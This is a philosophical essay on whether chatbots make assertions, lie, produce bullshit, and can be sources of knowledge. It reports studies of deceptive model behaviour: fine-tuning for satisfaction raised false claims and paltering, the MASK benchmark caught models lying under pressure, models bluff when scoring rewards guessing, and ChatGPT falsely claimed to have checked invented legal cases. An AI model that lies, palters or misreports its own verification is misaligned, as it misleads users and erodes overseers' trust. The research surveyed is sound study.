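The second step is the doubtful one. Written text includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes, such as the economists' explanation of the rain in Murcia, as well as records of which events occur together. Fine-tuning by reward also goes beyond passive observation, because it lets a model try out answers and receive results. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only which causal words go together. He starts from Pearl's view of language models and acknowledges that other researchers dispute it.

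Tests of theory of mind present another problem for Tiehen. In one, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. In another study, it scored 93% on questions with six layers of belief about belief, compared with 82% for people. Tiehen replies that children have to infer other people's pain because they cannot see it, whereas the words "pain" and "crying" both appear in a model's training text, so it can learn how often they go together. He adds that if models had a theory of mind, they would use it all the time to get what they want, by lying, pleading and making threats. He finds little sign of this, although he grants that experiments from 2024, in which a model seemed to try to deceive people, deserve further study.

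This is a strange place to look for an understanding of people, because developers train chatbots to be helpful. A chatbot that understood people would more often show it by explaining the same thing differently to a child and to an engineer. Tiehen also accepts that his argument may fail if asserting something is only expressing a belief, without intending to affect the hearer's mind.

### Moore's paradox

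Assertion is connected to belief. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though it could be true, since it often rains without people knowing. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining represents themselves as believing it, and this speaker then denies believing it. The sentence isn't absurd if the speaker is only reading it aloud.

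Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used the puzzle to test whether language models can distinguish asserting from reciting. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open-weight models on 200 propositions such as "The side gate is closed". They gave each proposition three endings: Moore's "but I don't believe that", the harmless "but that's okay" and the contradictory "but it isn't". They told the models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore's between the harmless one and the contradiction. Rewording Moore's sentence did not generally make the models more likely to accept it.

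The researchers then set the sentences in a classroom, where a teacher asks each pupil to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's sentence is "The side gate is closed", and she says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This now makes sense, because she is reading the first half and asserting only the second. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models accepted each sentence in the classroom than when Robin simply asserted it.

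| What Robin says | Models that reasoned first | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet sentence, "but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| The worksheet sentence, "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

The last row is a check on whether the models respond to the difference between reading a sentence and asserting it. "It's my turn" is not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it, and the classroom setting should not make the sentence acceptable. Most of the models did respond to the difference.

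Zheng and colleagues also asked whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about Robin's state of mind. In a standard theory of communication, a listener works backwards from what a speaker would say:

L(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × S(sentence | situation)

Here P is how likely the situation was beforehand, S is how likely a speaker in that situation is to choose the sentence, and L is how likely the listener should think the situation is after hearing it. If a speaker in that situation would never say the sentence, S is zero and the listener should rule the situation out.

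Each model was asked what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin has good evidence but does not believe what it shows, like someone who has seen the inspection results for a glass walkway but still cannot believe it is safe. When asked what she would say, most models had her follow her belief and deny that it was safe, as the belief norm allows, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". Yet when given that sentence, most of the same models included this situation among those she might be in.

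Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, a model acting as listener allowed 2% to 34% of the situations in which it would not use Moore's kind of sentence as speaker, depending on the model family. With reasoning, it allowed 27% to 58%. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences rather than work out what the speaker must have in mind.

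That fits Tiehen's suspicion that models can get the right answer without a theory of mind, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot assert. People, too, may recognise Moore's sentences as odd without working through a speaker's possible states of mind, and Williams and Bayne cite research suggesting that people often rely on cruder shortcuts in conversation. The models were also judging Robin's speech rather than making claims of their own, and larger commercial models may do better.

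### Whether anyone can penalise a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, put the objection from norms in its most developed form. They think that current chatbots cannot assert because nobody can penalise them for asserting badly:

1. A speaker can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are.
2. Assertion is a social practice with norms, so a speaker can assert only if those it talks to can sanction it for breaking them.
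3. They can sanction it only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
4. Losing credibility is not bad for current chatbots, because they have no interests.
5. So current chatbots cannot assert.

Models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement, since their function is to continue text, but models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots also meet two of the three conditions on sanctions, because people notice which chatbots are reliable and human ratings shape how models answer.

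They defend the remaining condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their complaints, but hardly anyone would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it.

Training on human ratings looks much like pressing the button. A low rating changes the model's parameters so that similar answers become less likely. That corrects the model, but it is a sanction only if it is bad for the model. Butlin and Viebahn think that for anything to be bad for the system, it would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings. If a chatbot turned out to care how training changes it, a low rating could be a sanction, which would cast doubt on their fourth premise.

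Ratings also differ from ordinary sanctions in who imposes them. When a friend gives someone bad directions, the person who got lost can hold it against the friend, whereas the raters who train a chatbot are usually not the people it later misleads. A misled user can report the answer, but if developers use the report to train a new version, the correction changes that version and not the one that gave the answer.

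A critic might say that the third premise is too strong, since a dying person with nothing left to lose can still assert that the will is in the desk. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that such a person still has interests and that their premise requires only the capacity to be sanctioned. Toddlers are a harder case, because Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for a toddler in any robust sense. If that doubt is correct, either toddlers do not assert when they announce what they did today, or assertion does not always require being open to sanction.

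### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots do not make assertions, basing the argument on what people in a conversation owe each other. When a stranger at a station asks for directions, a cooperative speaker considers what the stranger wants to find out and tries to answer correctly. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect. People in a joint activity owe each other this respect, because anyone who benefits from it without returning it is taking advantage. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same.

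Users do not seem to owe chatbots discursive respect. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence should explain or apologise, but a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is answering has nothing to apologise for. Almotahari infers that chatbots have no discursive respect and so cannot speak cooperatively. The best examples of assertion pass on knowledge through cooperation, and making assertions requires the ability to do this, so chatbots cannot assert.

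Some philosophers think it doesn't matter whether chatbots have the right attitudes, as long as their outputs inform people the way human assertions do. Freiman and Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. Almotahari answers that passengers can learn from the computer only as they would from any reliable signal, not by taking someone's word. Very young children also don't make assertions in this strict sense, because adults mostly keep the conversation going for them.

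The exception for children weakens the argument because it shows that discursive respect need not be mutual. An adult can take proper account of what a child wants to know without the child owing anything in return, and perhaps a chatbot can do the same for a user. Almotahari argues that chatbots are not owed respect because disrespect cannot harm them, but the capacity to be harmed seems different from the ability to get things right for someone. The closed tab is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who puts down a letter halfway through owes the writer no apology, even though the letter may be full of assertions.

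### Three views in between

Several philosophers have tried to explain why chatbots seem to make assertions without granting that they fully do. The oldest proposal is that a chatbot makes assertions on someone else's behalf. In 2013 Philip Nickel gave the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The girl speaks, but the father is responsible for the request. On this view, the person or company behind a chatbot likewise makes a "proxy assertion" through it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The idea works well there because the department takes responsibility for whatever the system issues.

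The proxy account works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. The father knew what he wanted his daughter to say, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has considered most of the sentences their chatbots produce. Butlin and Viebahn add a dilemma: if the proxy only reads out a script, it is just passing on someone else's words, which doesn't describe most of what chatbots do. If it chooses its own words, as a spokesperson does, it makes assertions about what the other party thinks, and so needs whatever abilities assertion requires.

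Fintan Mallory proposed in 2023 that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, with the chatbot as a prop, like a cardboard box that children treat as a fire engine. That would explain why the conversation feels real even if the chatbot asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. Users also rely on chatbots, whereas children don't rely on the box to put out fires. Mallory suggests that people can learn from the pretence as scientists learn from their models. But if scientific theories are make-believe in the same sense, it is unclear what is special about calling a chatbot's assertions fictional.

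Williams and Bayne think that chatbots make proto-assertions, which have only some features of assertion, or have them only to a degree. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day is doing something like asserting, but may only partly understand the word, the parent's state of mind, or the rules of assertion. Chatbots are much better than toddlers at explaining and defending what they say, but nobody can sanction them in the full sense. The recalibrating thermometer has almost none of the other features, so it does not make proto-assertions.

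Green and Michel object that an act either is an assertion or is not, just as a bet is either placed or not. Williams and Bayne reply that the abilities behind assertion develop gradually, much as a child learns to walk. They seem right about the abilities, but assertion also changes what people owe one another. The main difficulty with proto-assertion is that someone deciding whether to rely on an answer wants to know whether anyone has vouched for it, and "partly" doesn't help them much. It also leaves open who should be held responsible when the claim is false.

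### Who answers for a false claim

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a film starts at eight when it starts at seven. A friend who made the same mistake would owe an apology or an explanation to that user, not to the public at large. The chatbot may output "I apologize", but if it cannot owe anybody anything, the apology fulfils no obligation. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that often nobody else owes the user an apology or an explanation either.

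Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a future household assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon should correct the mistake, because the owner placed the order with Amazon. But if the assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it makes no sense to blame Amazon. The company sold a device that has to learn, warned the owner that it would make mistakes, and had no control over that statement. Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to chatbots or accept that they do not really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do, and prefers the first option.

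A company that knows its chatbot will sometimes state falsehoods is responsible for how it tests and sells the chatbot, even if it could not have predicted a particular sentence. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) thinks that language models can be sensitive to norms but cannot be responsible under them at all. Leighton warns that if people confuse the two abilities, developers and the organisations that use chatbots may avoid answering for the harm they cause.

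A company can correct a fault, warn its users and pay compensation, but it usually cannot answer the question "How do you know?" about a sentence that none of its employees wrote or read. The chatbot can offer reasons, but if Leighton is right, it is not responsible for them. It can also cite a source, much as MacFarlane allows an asserter to refer a challenger to someone else. If it links to the cinema's own listings, the user at least has a claim that they can ask somebody to defend.

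## Whether a chatbot can lie, be honest or not care about the truth

People who say something false may be mistaken, may be lying, or may not care whether it is true. Critics have accused chatbots of all three. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether the cheapest phone on sale supports 5G, and it answers yes. What kind of answer this is depends on the product table that the shop has given the chatbot:

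- The table wrongly lists 5G. The chatbot has made a false statement, as an honest shop assistant would after reading the same table.
- The table shows that the phone has no 5G. The answer now looks like a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a standard definition, on which lying is stating what one believes to be false, with the intention that the hearer accept it as true.
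- The table has no entry for 5G, and the chatbot answers yes because customers like that answer. This fits what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that liars have to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while bullshitters pay no attention to it. Bullshit can therefore be true, as the chatbot's answer would be if the phone happened to support 5G. According to a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, bullshitters may not mislead anyone about the facts, but they do mislead people about their aims, because they seem to be trying to inform.

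### The argument that chatbots produce bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit even when its answers are true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Their argument for soft bullshit runs as follows:

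1. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
2. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is to produce text that could pass for a person's, whether or not the text is true.
4. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, so what it produces is at least soft bullshit.

Unlike a rock, which is also indifferent to truth, a chatbot produces sentences that look like claims. The three philosophers suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like an ordinary conversation partner. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process generates both its true and false answers.

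The second step is not enough to support the conclusion. An automatic announcement at a railway station has no intentions and sounds like a claim, yet people don't call it bullshit when it gives the right platform, because the railway built the system to report where the trains are. So the argument depends on the third step, about what developers design chatbots to do.

That step describes pretraining well, but not all of the training that follows. When developers fine-tune a model on questions with checkable answers, they reward it for being correct. Hicks, Humphries and Slater compare training to selective breeding, and think such selection can give a system something like aims. By the same reasoning, a model selected for correct answers has correctness among its aims.

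They could reply that developers also train chatbots on human ratings. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters prefer full, confident answers over "I don't know", and that the reward therefore doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. This is overstated, because raters do reward true answers on subjects they know, though on other subjects they can reward only how an answer sounds. How much a chatbot's answers depend on the truth may therefore vary with its training and the topic, and researchers can measure this.

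### The gap between what a model believes and what it claims

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested small language models as shopping assistants, in a setting much like the phone shop. In each of 3,600 scenarios, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the model could see about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared models before and after fine-tuning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Meta's Llama-3-8b told the customer that the product had the feature.

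| What the model could see | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The second row resembles lying and the third resembles bullshit, and fine-tuning greatly increased both. When the researchers asked the model the question in multiple-choice form, its answers suggested that it had mainly stopped reporting what it otherwise treated as true, and had not become much more confused about the products.

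To measure this, Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement in the multiple-choice test, which the researchers treat as its belief, and its claim to the user. The claim counts as 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says false.

Suppose a model gives four statements the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it tells users that the first two are true and the last two false, *r* is about 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and last true and the middle two false, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs. If it calls the first two false and the last two true, the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. In the experiment, fine-tuning raised the index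 by 0.285.

The fine-tuned model still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it, so it was not wholly indifferent to truth. The models were also small and trained for customer satisfaction, whereas commercial developers reward correct answers too. The experiment is good evidence that training on satisfaction can produce bullshit, but it cannot show how much of it today's leading chatbots produce.

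The fine-tuning pleased its raters, who gave more than 80% of the responses top marks. Yet it also increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot palters if it tells an investor that a fund has "historically demonstrated strong returns" and leaves out the high risk. Checking each sentence for truth would not catch this. Before fine-tuning, paltering and unsupported claims harmed customers' choices about equally. Afterwards, paltering harmed them most, and its estimated effect had nearly doubled.

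### Why guessing pays

Rewards other than customer satisfaction can also encourage a model to bluff. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers score tests. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Pretraining makes such errors likely because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues' analysis predicts that a model with only pretraining will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but most tests reward guessing.

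Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

if it answers. When wrong answers cost nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, which beats the 0 points for admitting ignorance. When a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = −2.2 points, so the model should decline. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is still worth 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. In general, answering pays only if

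*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*),

which gives a threshold of 75% when *L* is 3 and 90% when *L* is 9. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a factual question twice and declined to answer if the two responses disagreed. This reduced errors but lowered the share of questions answered correctly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and scored the answers by it, the remedy improved the results at every penalty they tried. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

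Guessing in an exam is not dishonest, because the examiner expects it, but a chatbot's users often cannot tell which answers are guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Models hedged more when they were wrong, but answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time. Even a model whose internal probabilities are accurate can mislead people. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that assigns a 70% probability to each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. It introduces every answer with "The answer is", so users get no warning about the 15 wrong ones.

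Kalai and colleagues want ordinary benchmarks to state a penalty for errors, so that a model can adjust to it. Choosing the penalty is harder outside a test. They point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Their argument also explains only why models guess when they lack information, not why the shopping assistant claimed a feature that its own product information ruled out.

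### Separating honesty from accuracy

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark for cases like that one, in which a model has the right information and may still say something false. They wanted to measure honesty separately from accuracy, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. The test works in three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model about a fact in neutral terms, several times and in different ways. If its answers agree, they count as its belief.
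2. They ask again in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement.
3. They compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

A model that is wrong about the poverty rate and repeats its mistake under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Contradicting its belief counts as lying even if the statement is true, just as a geographer lies by giving a tourist the correct answer, "Madrid", while believing it is wrong and intending to mislead.

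Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Newer results vary widely. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses a private set of 500 examples, honesty scores run from 42.4% to 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% when it reasons before answering. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports honesty scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it compared. According to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, most of seven newer models fit the old pattern, in which more accurate models were no more honest, but two were highly accurate and much more honest than the pattern predicted.

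Making models more capable therefore does not inevitably make them dishonest, but it does not ensure honesty either. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports large differences in honesty even between models of similar size and accuracy, which suggests that training matters. Researchers can also make a model more honest by adjusting its activations, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Progress can also reverse, as when Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

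Evasion raises some models' scores, because the benchmark counts every response that is not a lie as honest. If a model states its belief in 60% of cases, lies in 10% and avoids the question in 30%, it scores 90%. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and cases without a clear belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses. A reader raised this problem in the LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* and suggested leaving evasions out, which would give the model in this example 60 out of 70, or 86%. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades has told no lies and that the score should reflect this. Both measures are reasonable, but for a user who wants a straight answer, it is more useful to know how often a model gives one.

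It is less certain that the models are lying in the full sense, because MASK does not test whether they intend to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues instead chose situations where a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody. In about a third of the private examples, the user asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. The model is then more like a ghostwriter for someone who already knows the text is false. The best candidates for lies are the 27% of examples where the instructions privately give the model a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.

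An interpretationist could call these lies if attributing to the model a belief and an aim to mislead predicts its behaviour well. Someone who thinks models have no intentions can say the person who wrote the instructions is lying through the chatbot. On either view, a system that had the correct information has told the user something false.

### Whether telling the truth takes something to lose

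Some philosophers would not call a chatbot honest even if it scored 100% on MASK. Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, draw on Michel Foucault and Martin Heidegger to argue that people speak truthfully because their finite lives are at stake in what they say. In their view, a chatbot risks nothing because it has no body, anxiety or conscience. It only recombines what Heidegger called idle talk, the things people repeat because everyone says them.

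Kim and Jo use pain as an example. A doctor can give a standard description of pain, but a patient who describes their own pain is trying to express something that the description may miss. For Kim and Jo, this kind of truth depends on the speaker's relation to themselves as well as on whether a sentence matches the facts.

An anonymous reference book is a good test of their view. Suppose an old table lists the distances between Spanish towns, and its unknown compilers have all died. Nothing is at stake for the book, and nobody who made it can suffer if it is wrong. Yet its distances are true if they match the roads, and a traveller can rely on them if the book has proved accurate. Having something at stake is therefore not necessary for producing truths or for helping people find them.

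Kim and Jo could answer that the book contains truths but does not tell them, or that its compilers once staked their reputations on it. The first answer makes their claim about the act of telling, which is close to the view that only a speaker who can be sanctioned can assert something. The second answer also applies to chatbots, because their developers have reputations to lose.

Their view is more convincing when a chatbot's output is about itself. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry" and that the user's trust was important to it. Magnus and colleagues consider such apologies bullshit, because a serious apology accepts responsibility and commits the speaker to doing better. Treating the apology as real tells the user nothing about the world beyond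 the chatbot, whereas a user can learn something about Spain by treating a chatbot's answer about Spain as if it were an assertion.

### A legal duty for the companies

A company can be held to account even if its chatbot cannot. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue that the law should require providers to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They draw on Frankfurt but worry less about obvious inventions than about small errors and oversimplifications that even experts may overlook. One slightly wrong answer about history may do little damage, but millions of them could gradually degrade what a society knows.

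Existing law deals poorly with this kind of harm. Wachter and colleagues surveyed European Union law and found rules against speech that defames people, invades their privacy, discriminates against them or endangers public safety. A misleading summary of a scientific debate may do none of these. Legal duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors and state institutions, and rarely to private companies.

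The most promising precedent Wachter and colleagues found comes from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamation caused by its autocomplete suggestions, which were generated by software much like a chatbot's answers are. The researchers want to go beyond defamation and create a duty to minimise careless speech, covering general-purpose models and the commercial products built on them. Providers would have to bring their models closer to reliable sources, use a wider and more representative range of sources, and open the process to democratic input.

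They do not think voluntary efforts are enough, because truthfulness competes with other goals, such as profit and winning customers. Disclaimers don't solve the problem either, because providers advertise their chatbots as capable assistants while warning, in easily missed notices, that the answers may be wrong. A legal duty would change the companies' incentives without requiring a court to decide whether a chatbot has beliefs or intentions.

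Somebody would have to decide what counts as true, and a government could use that power against its critics. Wachter and colleagues' emphasis on open processes and varied sources partly answers this objection, since a regulator could examine how a company selects sources and tests answers without ruling on each disputed claim. The duty would also need a sensible measure of success, because if it penalised only errors, a company could comply by making its chatbot decline every difficult question.

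Reliable sources can also be wrong. In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, Joe Slater recalls that Google's AI-generated search summary once cited geologists as recommending that people eat at least one small rock a day. The claim came from the satirical website The Onion, and few readers would have believed it. Slater is more concerned about false claims that most people, or even most experts, accept. A chatbot that repeats them could make them harder to challenge, even if its provider met a duty to follow the best available sources.

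## Whether people can learn truths from a chatbot

Even if the law held companies responsible for their chatbots' errors, users would still have to decide whether to believe a particular answer. They can do so before philosophers agree on whether chatbots know or assert anything, because people can learn a truth from a source that does not know it.

Some philosophers deny that people can learn truths from a chatbot. On the transmission view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the counterexample of Stella, a creationist teacher. She doesn't know what she tells her pupils about evolution, because she doesn't believe it, yet they seem to learn it from her. She is a good source because she keeps to the textbooks. Defenders of the transmission view could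 reply that the pupils learn from the textbook writers, who do have the knowledge. But then people could learn from a chatbot in the same way, whenever the writers of its training text knew what they were writing about.

A chatbot may lose information in training that a textbook would preserve. Reynolds argues that learning from human testimony supports a model's answers only if the corrections people made survive training. Reynolds expects general patterns to survive better than a claim's exact wording, its source or the reasons to doubt it. A user might therefore read that a treatment works without learning that the only study behind it was tiny.

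### A witness, a thermometer, a library and a chatbot

Suppose someone wants to know how hot it was in Madrid at noon yesterday. A witness says it was about 31 degrees. Believing the witness means relying on their senses, memory and honesty, and the listener can ask how they know. A thermometer's log depends on a physical link between the air and the reading, not on honesty, and anyone can test the thermometer against another one. A library has yesterday's newspaper with the weather report. The library doesn't vouch for the temperature, but the reader can see who reported it.

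If a user asks for a figure about yesterday's weather in Madrid, a chatbot without a search tool can only give one typical of the time of year, since nothing connects its answer to that day's weather. With a search tool, it can find the weather service's page and report the figure. It then works like a librarian reading the page aloud, and a user who worries about a misreading can open the page.

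In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) quotes Yiu and colleagues, who compare chatbots to writing, print and libraries, technologies that pass information from one group of people to another. The comparison suits a chatbot that links to its sources better than one that answers from training alone. A library keeps each book separate, under its author's name, whereas training blends millions of texts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, but a chatbot does not copy any one author's text. Users can still learn from a blended answer what a lot of people say about the topic, as Robin Hill writes in *Communications of the ACM*.

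A chatbot's answer from training alone is most like an instrument reading, because the user's best reason to believe it is that similar answers have usually been right. But unlike a thermometer, which measures one thing, a chatbot answers questions on every subject, and its accuracy varies by subject.

### Trust by default or on evidence

Philosophers call any case of telling somebody something "testimony." They disagree about when a hearer is justified in believing what is said.

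Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, think that a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. If a friend says that he has a new puppy, the hearer might reason that the friend has always been right about his pets. This rule protects people from gullibility but is demanding. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel knows almost nothing about the stranger, yet seems justified in following the directions. Three-year-olds learn from parents whose record they have not been able to check. Reductionists could appeal to the general honesty of people, but this is hard to establish without relying on testimony, because someone who checks Alice's word against Bill's then has to check Bill's.

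Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason not to. Reid thought God or nature had inclined people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Jennifer Lackey tests this view with a story about aliens who drop a notebook, seemingly in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would still seem irrational to believe it. Lackey proposes a compromise in which the hearer needs only enough evidence to make belief reasonable, but the speaker must actually be reliable.

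A first-time user who knows nothing about chatbots is in much the same position as the finder of the notebook. Reid's case for default trust concerns human nature, so it doesn't extend to a system that developers may have trained to please its users. Reductionism is easier to apply because it requires only evidence of reliability, and most users have seen many chatbot answers turn out to be right or wrong. They need that evidence for each subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that friends are usually reliable about which music they like and less so about politics, and a chatbot's accuracy varies at least as much.

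### Theories built for people who answer for their word

Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that the standard theories of testimony assume a human speaker who intends to inform, can be held responsible, and can be trusted in a sense that allows for betrayal. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, not the computer. Annette Baier similarly distinguishes trust, which only a person can betray, from mere reliance, as when someone relies on a shelf and is disappointed when it collapses.

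On the assurance view, someone who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open guarantees that it is, and this guarantee, rather than any evidence, helps to justify the friend's belief. A chatbot that cannot answer for what it outputs cannot give such a guarantee. But suppose Evelyn overhears the conversation. Her belief that the shop is open seems just as well justified as the friend's, though nobody has guaranteed anything to her. If the shop turns out to be shut, only the friend can complain to the speaker. The guarantee therefore seems to affect what the speaker owes the hearer more than what the hearer can learn, and chatbot users could learn without one, as Evelyn does.

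Elizabeth Fricker reaches a similar conclusion about automated announcements at railway stations. She calls them "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making statements. Yet passengers who learn that the voice is automated have as good a reason to believe it as before.

Freiman suggests a separate category, AI-testimony, for outputs that express a proposition, reach the hearer without another human directly involved, and seem to the hearer like human speech. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* contrasts such revisions to the concept of testimony with an approach that keeps the existing concept and models AI systems as if they were testifiers. Philosophers can use either approach to describe what chatbots do, but users can't use them to decide which answers to believe.

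Many users treat chatbots as people who tell them things. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that users argue with them and get frustrated when the answers are evasive. Chatbots encourage this by using the first person, apologising and correcting themselves. Users may therefore judge an answer by signs that are useful only when a person is speaking.

### When the usual checks fail

Magnus considers a user who has only the text in the chat window. He thinks neither transparency nor reliability solves this user's problem, although developers often say that people will trust AI systems with these qualities. Companies keep many details of their models secret, and even a user who knew them all could not work out how likely an answer was to be true. An overall percentage of true answers would not help much either, because accuracy varies with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of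 the question, which is the reference-class problem again. Accuracy can also change whenever a company adjusts its model.

People have several ways of judging a claim by a stranger online, and Magnus argues that chatbots frustrate most of them:

- **Style.** Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right.
- **Plausibility.** Readers can still reject absurd answers. ChatGPT once said that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name itself rules out. But a plausible answer may be only a guess, and the wording may not show it.
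- **Testing on familiar ground.** If an expert is right about everything the reader can check, it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about risk in science and then go badly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which is closely related but much more obscure.

Magnus took these examples from the ChatGPT of 2023. In the same year, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Many chatbots can now search, so a lawyer can ask for a link to each case and read it.

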